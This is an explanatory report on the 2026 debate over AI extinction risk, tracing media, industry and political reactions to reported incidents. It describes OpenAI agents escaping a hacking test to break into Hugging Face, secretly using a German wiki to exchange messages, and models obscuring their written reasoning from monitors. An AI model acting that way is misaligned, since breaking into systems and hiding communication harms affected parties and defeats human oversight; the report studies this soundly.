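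Some of July's coverage did present the attack as a loss of control. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) described the risk of models "going rogue" and quoted Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who called AI models "fundamentally unpredictable and ultimately uncontrollable". The article, which *Fortune* filed under cybersecurity, didn't mention that Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%. In *Scientific American*'s *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, the Oxford engineer Philip Torr compared AI to the genie in *Aladdin*, who grants exactly what people ask for. Torr said the model "wasn't malicious" and had pursued a badly specified goal. He expected more such surprises, some of them dangerous.

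Two members of Congress went further on 23 July, when they cited the attack in a bill that would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* pointed out that the draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told anyone about the break-in. The sponsors were using the incident as an example for a proposal they had already written.

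By the end of August, METR's findings had made the incident look much worse, and OpenAI was calling the agents' actions "misaligned" with their assigned tasks. Even then, the "nightmare scenario" in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) was a swarm of agents attacking banks, hospitals and utilities, a disaster that most people would survive.

### OpenAI's warnings

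In the first week of September, OpenAI's leaders began to talk about what the next models might do. At a G20 summit on 2 September, Sam Altman told Axios (2026) that models were becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody". He expected progress on safety to set the pace of development from then on. He said things had gone "quite well so far" and attributed his caution to the general speed of progress rather than the Hugging Face attack. The interview also served as publicity, because OpenAI was about to release a new model, GPT-6 Astra. That week, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who had joined OpenAI, published a memo about future agents that would have no human owner and would run in so many places that nobody could switch them off.

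On 4 September, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters) reported another incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, a website that visitors can edit, and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI confirmed this only after the report appeared, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). This gave people a reason to doubt that the companies had disclosed everything.

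On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay in which he called for "extreme caution" and supplied much of the argument that connects a hacking incident to a danger for everyone. He first argued that rewarding a model for good behaviour works well on average but may fail in situations that the training did not cover. His example was the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke into computers anyway, against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. He added that developers can also build a model's character from well-chosen training text, but if they then train the model hard enough on difficult goals, it may learn to bend its principles to fit those goals.

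Since training is unreliable, developers need to check the models it produces. OpenAI's main method is to read the reasoning a model writes down while it works, but Pachocki reported that this was becoming less dependable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki also expected AI to do more and more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If that happens, people could have much more capable systems than today's and fewer ways to check them.

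He concluded that no laboratory had solved these problems well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Yet OpenAI was still directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, because he thought a company could not stay at the frontier without it.

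The worst outcome Pachocki described was that humans might lose control of their future. He did not mention extinction or give any probability. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, went further on 9 September, the day he joined the company's board. He expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) built without better alignment, and wrote that "most people could die" as a result. Each step in this argument is open to dispute. The International AI Safety Report had concluded earlier in the year that existing systems could not cause such a loss of control.

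### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. News organisations most often repeated his sentence about his colleagues, "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". He added that this could happen by the end of the decade and that he was not describing a marketing stunt.

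*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped, and he did not think private companies should make such a decision alone. The next day he told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors but feared that it would. He also cited the recent hacking incidents as evidence of the danger. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

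Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied the same night. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account.

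Coxon described what people in the industry thought could happen by about 2030, without giving a number. Hubinger gave a number for a period running to 2036 and presented it as his personal view. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) combined the two claims into a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which was Coxon's timeframe.

Hubinger's 10% is what researchers call a p(doom), short for the probability of doom, and nobody has a scientific way to calculate it. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, and others the collapse of civilisation. The headline of Wright (2026), *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, dismissed the whole practice. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance at 10–20%, told CNN in August that anyone offering such a figure was "just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Inside a laboratory,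 10% may mean little more than that researchers are very unsure and the outcome could be terrible. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) observed that the public heard something else. To most people, it sounded like an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of planes would end in catastrophe.

### From X to the evening news

By 10 September, Coxon's post had 159 million views and Hubinger's reply had 41 million, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). X may count the same person several times, and a view can last a second, so these figures show how widely the posts spread but not how many people read them or agreed. Newton, a technology columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, admitted that Coxon's post made little impression on him at first. He had just written a column urging readers to take OpenAI's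 warnings seriously, and Coxon seemed to be repeating them.

The press reacted faster. Axios alone published at least four articles about the warning on 9 September. That evening Bret Baier interviewed Coxon on Fox News, as The Daily Wire recounted in a hostile commentary. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) linked to an explainer about AI agents that hack systems without human input. On the same day, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found more websites that OpenAI's agents appeared to have used without permission.

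On 10 September, *The Washington Post* published a report by Nitasha Tiku on how long researchers had been warning that AI could kill everyone. Newton drew on it to point out that Hubinger had been giving such warnings for years. In a 2022 talk, Hubinger had guessed that a model in a situation where it thought it could kill people "just murders us".

By 14 September the subject had reached the main evening newscasts. ABC and NBC led with the dangers of AI, while CBS was calmer, according to Bonilla's *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (2026). Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a conservative site that looks for liberal bias, and accused the networks of spreading hysteria. But he also called AI the "consensus top story" of the day, and he had no motive to exaggerate how seriously the networks took it. Coxon did not prompt all of this coverage, since Anthropic's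 chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown that month.

Journalists soon examined their own part in this. In *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, the French media critic Thibault Prévost (2026) complained that one week's panic had lumped together a hacking "civilisation" of machines, a whistleblower's prophecy and the odds of extinction, and that this greatly benefited the industry. WNYC's public radio programme *On the Media* devoted much of its 18 September episode, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, to the subject. On 22 September, Linehan (2026) wrote in *The Irish Times* that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers" (*Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*).

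Six months earlier, there had been much less discussion of human extinction. In March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy released a podcast titled *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). The discussion that continued was largely between the industry and its critics. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, had blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' poor opinion of the technology.

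### Was it the incidents or the messengers?

Perhaps the incidents were the main cause of the debate, and any insider who spoke plainly in September would have caused a similar stir. It may instead have started because of who was speaking, and would have done so even without the break-ins. Or perhaps both were necessary. Earlier warnings allow a rough test of these explanations. The view counts in the table come from Newton and from Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

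| Date | Who gave the warning | What they said | Break-ins by AI agents already public? | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Evan Hubinger, in a talk | A model that thinks it can kill people may do so | No | |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, leaving OpenAI | Safety had come second to products | No | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, leaving Anthropic | The world is in peril | No | About 1 million in 48 hours |
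| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | Government should support tools to pace AI development | Yes | |
| August 2026 | Geoffrey Hinton, on CNN | 10–20% chance of catastrophe | Yes | |
| 6 September 2026 | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist | No laboratory can responsibly go on at full speed for long | Yes | |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Yes | 159 million |
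| 8 September 2026 | Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic | Above 10% chance of extinction within a decade | Yes | 41 million |

Sharma's resignation is the best evidence that the incidents mattered. He had worked on Anthropic's safeguards team, and he left in February, before any of the break-ins were public and only seven months before Coxon left the company. Newton remembered the reaction as a "minor stir", and Coxon's post drew roughly 150 times as many views over a similar period. But the two cases differed in other ways too. Sharma wrote in a poetic style about "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, and he planned to study poetry, as NE Herald's *'World in peril’* reported. No senior colleague followed his letter with a numerical estimate of the risk. A blunter letter might well have reached more people even in February, when posts about AI could already draw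 an enormous audience. An AI investor's post about the pace of progress passed 100 million views that month, according to Stewartson (2026) in *AI could kill all humans!*, but it did not start a comparable debate about extinction.

Hubinger's 2022 talk shows that his opinion alone was not enough to cause alarm, but the incidents were not necessarily what made the difference, because almost everything else had changed too. By 2026 Hubinger led a team at a company worth $965 billion, and people could judge the technology for themselves by using Claude, which was not available to the public in 2022.

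Warnings issued after the break-ins are a better test of how much the messenger mattered. Hinton, who is far more famous than Hubinger, gave much the same odds on CNN in August, when the Hugging Face attack was already well known. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July letter. Neither warning set off a debate like September's, so the incidents plus a distinguished name were evidently not enough. Both came before the worst details emerged in late August, which may explain the muted response, but it doesn't explain why Pachocki's warning didn't set off the debate either. He published two days before Coxon, when the facts and the public mood were practically the same. He was also much more senior than Coxon, and Newton thought the two men had raised the same themes.

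Seniority therefore cannot explain Coxon's reach. Unlike Pachocki, he said outright that people could die, and he gave up his job and his unvested shares. He also had Hubinger's support. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport argued that warnings from former employees were nothing new and that the real shock was the replies from people still at Anthropic. Axios likewise wrote that Hubinger's support had made the warning "vastly more explosive". This is plausible, but the two posts appeared so close together that nobody can tell how far Coxon's would have spread alone. By speaking first, Pachocki may also have made Coxon harder to dismiss as a disgruntled employee.

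The evidence therefore best fits the view that it took both the incidents and the insiders' warnings to start a debate about extinction. A break-in at a software company does not by itself suggest that everyone might die, and few reporters drew that conclusion in July. Insiders made that connection, and the incidents gave them an example, which Hubinger had lacked in 2022. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the Hugging Face attack had already rattled Washington by the time Coxon posted. Even someone who had long distrusted the AI companies could find the attack more persuasive than years of argument. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on a forum where people have discussed extinction for years, describes feeling the danger for the first time.

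Americans had also turned against AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, especially data centres and electricity bills, which complicates any comparison with earlier years. Lichtenberg noted that three trackers dated the turn against data centres to February and March 2026. By September, polls put opposition to a local data centre at 71% or higher, and 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about electricity prices. People who already disliked AI companies would more readily believe that those companies were gambling with lives, which helps explain why Coxon found a larger audience than Leike or Hinton had in earlier years. But this shift in opinion does not explain the delay from July to September, because it came before the Hugging Face attack.

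The other change was that Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. The sale gave business reporters a reason to follow the company closely and critics a reason to call the warnings marketing. Of the earlier warnings, only Pachocki's came so close to the sale, and he worked for a competitor. The comparisons therefore cannot show how much of the attention Anthropic would have received anyway.

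Luck probably played a part as well. Lichtenberg drew on the availability cascade, a concept described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. This can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence of whether he was right. Small accidents, such as which large accounts share a post in its first hour, can also determine which of several similar posts takes off. The break-ins may have made such a debate likely that autumn, but it was partly chance that a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months started it.

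## Which prominent people changed their view, and what reasons did they give?

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed the same day. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, presented this as the heads of three leading AI companies calling for a global slowdown. All three had said years earlier that AI might be catastrophic, so the change may have been less sudden than it looked. A public figure who seems to have changed their mind may believe something new, be stressing an old belief, or be repeating it to people who had not listened before.

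### Dario Amodei

Amodei's best-known hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), describes what powerful AI could do for medicine, mental health and poor countries if things went well. In it he complained that people took him for a pessimist or a "doomer" because he talked so much about risk. He had been worried all along, though someone who read only that essay and the one from September 2026 might think he was an optimist who had become frightened. Axios noted in September that he had been giving its reporters warnings like Coxon's for years.

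In January 2026, months before the public knew of any break-in by an AI agent, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He still disliked "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had often sounded like religion or science fiction. Semafor picked out three dangers from the essay: AI seizing power for itself, autocratic states using it for repression, and individuals making biological weapons. He proposed safety research, transparency rules and limits on selling chips to China, and he wanted democracies to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that governments were too slow and compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs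 a whole day to say hello.

By September Amodei wanted AI to slow down as well, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared that its progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He granted that it had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but he worried that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its task could do far more. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

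He also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study in the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do cheat and break into computers, and he believed that another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a coherent reason for changing a policy without changing one's mind about the danger, though it is also convenient for him because it implies that he was right to ignore the pause letter.

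Under his three-step plan, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He did not use "pacing" to mean that anyone would stop training models.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, added some of the numbers and outlined a law that would require companies to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that his theory of how to make AI safe "remains the same",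 and he still thought a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

People who had wanted a slowdown for longer were unimpressed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50. After Amodei's second essay, he decided that 85 would have been fairer than 50. Häggström assumes that once AI is improving itself, it needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Anthropic's waits would then total 12 weeks, and the waits Amodei wants in law would total 12 to 18 months. The latter is close to the "extra year or two" he had asked for in September, though companies could keep using their older models for research in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in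 *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is longer than America's lead over China, so Lifland wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations.

Anthropic has mixed interests in a delay, which costs it money but costs less if rivals have to wait too. Amodei promised that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Investors do not seem to have minded. Parekh reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news of the second essay. Amodei had long believed in the danger, but he changed his view of how fast companies should go. He is the only one of the company heads who gave the break-ins as a main reason for that change.

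### The other company heads

Altman wrote in a 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 he signed the one-sentence extinction statement. He was less consistent about what to do. In May 2025 he told a Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. In September 2026 he posted on X that he agreed with Amodei about the need to pace the frontier, and that this had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks (Gupta, 2026, in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*).

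The attack on Hugging Face may have prompted the discussion, since those weeks followed it, but ten days earlier Altman had pointed to the general speed of progress instead. He had a motive to do so, because the agents were OpenAI's and concern about the whole industry's pace is less embarrassing for the company than concern about its own security. Either way, he had changed his position on policy since 2025, but there is little sign that he thought AI was more dangerous than he did in 2015.

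Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the same statement in 2023. By July 2026, Stephanie Chan, who signed the employees' letter, had named him among the leaders who publicly supported the ability to slow down. Axios later listed him among those who backed Amodei's call. Google competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, and a slowdown that covers everyone would not obviously hurt it. Hassabis was saying much the same thing to a larger audience, and nothing in this record suggests that his beliefs had changed.

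Musk has warned about AI the longest, and his warnings have had the least effect on his conduct. He compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014 and signed the pause letter in March 2023. A few months later he announced xAI, a company that would compete with the laboratories he had asked to pause. In early 2025 he put the chance that AI would annihilate humanity at 20%. So when he endorsed Amodei's essay, he was repeating what he had said for twelve years, and his record gives little reason to expect xAI to slow down because of it.

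A chief executive could support a slowdown in September without having to delay anything in October, because the agreement was hard to act on. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) also noted in its headline that putting the agreement into practice is harder.

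### What the employees said

Staff at the companies had asked for something similar before their bosses did. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down because each company and country was under pressure not to do so alone, but they did not say when anyone should use it.

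The statement does not mention the break-ins. Its stated reason is that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Organisers probably needed more than a week to collect so many names, so the idea may well be older than the news from Hugging Face. Some signers' comments come closer to the subject. Dawn Song cited ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they escaped, as evidence that agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Chan wrote of being surprised by the speed of progress every few months, despite updating the forecasts each time. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. People who worry privately may say nothing for fear of being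 alone, and a public list of 1,171 names shows them that they are not.

On 24 November Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies' internal models were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

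This report is more alarming than the July letter but harder to weigh. Outsiders can count the signers of a letter and look up many of them, whereas "many employees" might mean fifty people or a thousand, and the pages of evidence that would settle the matter are inside the companies. However, Axios had pointed out in September that laboratory staff are often warning about progress nobody else can see, because they work with new models weeks before the public does and have early training data on later ones months ahead. If the November account is right, the employees' worry had moved from the speed of future research to the behaviour of models they were already using.

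### Dwarkesh Patel and mathematics

Patel, who hosts a podcast that many AI researchers listen to, is the clearest case of a prominent person who changed his view. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". He doubted that laboratories were close to an AI that learns the way people do, because they were still training models on one skill at a time, such as using a web browser or writing a financial model in Excel. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

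AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason. He recalled that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

Success in mathematics does not automatically carry over to other fields. The philosopher Toby Ord had argued that AI was automating proofs but had shown very little evidence of asking powerful questions or finding new fields. Patel accepted this but argued that it mattered less for AI research, because AI companies mostly want to know whether a change in how they build a model makes it smarter or cheaper to train, and they can find out by trying it. Mathematicians are mostly looking for new concepts, and value a solved conjecture largely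 for the ideas it leads to. An AI that works tirelessly on well-defined problems and is good at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields would therefore be more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians.

He also had direct evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. METR had spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. The OpenAI figure measures only how much researchers used AI, not how much they discovered. METR's finding is the most useful of the three because it comes from outsiders and concerns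 output, although only on the kind of task AI does best.

The argument is weakest where answers are hard to check. A computer can check a proof quickly, but testing a new way to train a large model may take weeks and a great many chips. Some people also doubt that the change is visible yet. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a discussion released later that month, Patel responded to a reader who used AI at work every day and had seen no such change. He said he had himself spent a year and a half arguing that models' inability to learn on the job makes them less productive.

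In late August, Patel wrote a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack, which he also released as a video, *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (Patel, 2026). He dated his change of mind to the three months before 13 November, which include late August. This overlap doesn't show that the incidents changed his mind, because his change was about when AI will be able to do research, and an attack by misbehaving agents is poor evidence about that. Expecting superintelligence sooner also doesn't mean expecting it to go badly. Patel does not sell AI models, though a bold forecast could presumably help a podcast about AI.

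### Did the break-ins convert any optimists?

It is hard to find a clear case of an avowed optimist who changed their mind because of the break-ins, and the closest candidates all differ in some way. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, did change sides, but much earlier. In 2019 he represented Google at a dinner at OpenAI, where he went to argue that the company was being unreasonably cautious about its GPT-2 model. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) explained to his former self why he had become worried. He was still a "technical optimist", and that was why he worried, because a more capable model can do more harm. He thought he had been right about GPT-2 only because it wasn't capable enough to hurt anyone. The first threat on his list was cheap, large-scale cyberattacks by people using AI. He wrote this in March 2025, more than a year before the break-ins, in the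 week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic.

Ten days after Amodei's first essay, Rao (2026) published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, an argument for people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Its subtitle was "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". On this view, pacing helps advanced AI arrive sooner, so accelerationists can support it without giving up any of their optimism.

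Two less prominent writers did say that the attack had changed what they believed. One, who makes videos for an AI safety organisation, wrote *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*. This person had put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 15% without really feeling it, and had laughed at a scenario in which an AI decides to escape from a laboratory during a test. Something very like that scenario then happened, which is a good reason to change one's mind. The other, a software developer with more than 40 years' experience, wrote *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* after being visibly shaken by the news in July. The developer also said that AI had written four polished apps for their own use, though a year earlier they had expected such models to stall. Neither writer had been an optimist. The first already worked on AI safety, and the second had previously agreed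 with most points of view.

The table shows the main reasons that people gave for their change, which are not necessarily the real ones.

| Who | Break-ins | Faster progress in AI | Mathematics | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Yes | Yes | | How fast companies should go |
| Sam Altman | | Yes | | Public position on slowing down |
| Signers of the July letter | | Yes | | Asked for a way to slow down |
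| Dwarkesh Patel | | Yes | Yes | When superintelligence will arrive |
| Video maker at a safety organisation | Yes | | | How likely a loss of control is |
| Software developer | Yes | Yes | | How dangerous and how near it is |
| Nicholas Carlini (by March 2025) | | Yes | | Whether to worry at all |

Faster progress is given as a reason in nearly every row of the table, and the break-ins in fewer than half. Amodei, Patel and the employees would probably have changed their views in the same direction without the break-ins, because each had a reason that didn't depend on the incidents. The break-ins seem to have mattered most to people who had followed the argument for years and found it a little unreal.

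### Who did not move?

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. In June 2025 he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that the way to make a technology safe was to develop it in the open. In January 2026 he complained that respected people had done damage with stories about the end of the world, which scared others away from investments that would make AI safer. In early December, Parekh wrote that Huang and Amodei still disagreed about open models and China, as they had all year. Members of Congress "laid into" Huang at hearings that week, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Nvidia would lose sales if companies trained fewer models or if Washington tightened its export limits, so one would expect Huang to make these arguments whether or not he is right.

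Trump's adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of scaring people to achieve "regulatory capture", in which a powerful company shapes the rules to suit itself. He used the same phrase for Amodei's plan in November 2026. Someone who reads every warning from Anthropic as a bid for favourable rules will see a more urgent warning as a more determined bid, even after an incident in a rival's laboratory.

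Ege Erdil, an AI researcher known for expecting slow progress, appeared on Patel's podcast in April 2025 in an episode called "AGI is still 30 years away". He argued that progress depends heavily on computing power, including the power to run experiments, so a large supply of automated researchers would not be enough. In November 2026 he returned to debate Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, and he gave about a 20% chance that a burst of AI-driven research would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50% (Patel, 2026, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Yet the two agreed that even a 20% chance called for a serious plan.

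### Are people more persuasive when they argue against themselves?

A statement against the speaker's own interest is hard to dismiss as self-serving, and psychologists have found that it can make the speaker more convincing. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this in two experiments, reported in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). They attributed arguments about the powers of the courts to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, but about as persuasive as the prosecutor, or more so, when he argued for stronger ones.

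Political scientists have found something similar with party loyalty. In *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (2018), Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs gave about 1,300 Americans a correction of false claims about climate science and varied who made it. Corrections from Republicans, who were contradicting much of their own party, worked best.

Changing sides may also help speakers persuade people by making their arguments seem stronger. In *Conversion messages and attitude change* (2019), Benjamin Lyons and colleagues showed about 700 people clips of a talk by Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops and later defended them. Viewers who heard about his conversion became more favourable to the crops than viewers who heard only his case for them. This was because his arguments seemed stronger to them, not because they trusted him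 more. None of these experiments concerned AI, and a reaction on the day is weak evidence of what people will think a year later.

These findings don't fit company leaders well. It is clear what a criminal wants from the courts, but people disagree about what Amodei stands to gain from a slowdown, and critics regard his warnings as marketing. When a company says its product could become dangerously powerful, the obvious response, as Axios described, is to ask why the company is racing to build it. The leaders also don't tell conversion stories like Lynas's. Lynas said he had been wrong, whereas Amodei wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 and that his theory has not changed since.

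Employees who resign fit the findings of these experiments better, because they visibly give something up. The anonymous staff in the November report may also be taking a risk, but readers cannot see who they are or what they stand to lose. Based on the experiments, support for a slowdown would probably persuade the most people if it came from someone like Huang, who has argued against one for years and would lose money from it.

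## How did political leaders change what they said, and did they act on it?

On 14 September 2026, two days after the heads of three AI companies called for a slowdown, Jensen Huang took a phone call from President Trump during a live interview in Los Angeles. On speakerphone, Trump told thousands of technology executives and investors that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax" and that "the robots will not be taking over", as Basu reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). Eight weeks later, Trump told another interviewer that he didn't mind guardrails. His position changed much more on whether AI is dangerous than on whether the government should make rules about it.

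### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump had been milder at first. *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026) reports that on 13 September he played down the risks and rejected a slowdown but said that guardrails could be added. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) counted the next day as the third in a row on which he pushed back against calls for safety rules. That day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

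In the same series of posts, Trump called himself the "Hoax Buster" and compared the fear of AI to warnings about climate change, which he also considers a hoax (RTL Today's *Truth Social posts*, 2026). He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. Basu, a journalist, thought Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history. That is an interpretation of his motives, but it fits posts that present Trump himself as the main safeguard against AI.

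Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. His adviser David Sacks argues nearly the opposite, accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture". Both men oppose the rules, but the same rules are unlikely to both ruin Anthropic and entrench it. Neither argument is about whether the danger is real. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (a psychological operation) tied to the coming elections.

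On 14 September, Trump claimed credit for having already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The claim had some basis, because the government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). So the administration was willing to use its power against a particular company, but it objected to general rules that would apply to every company under any president.

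On 29 September Trump brought the heads of the leading companies to the White House to sign a voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories included Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They promised to put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent auditor check whether the controls worked, and set up a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), meaning that a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

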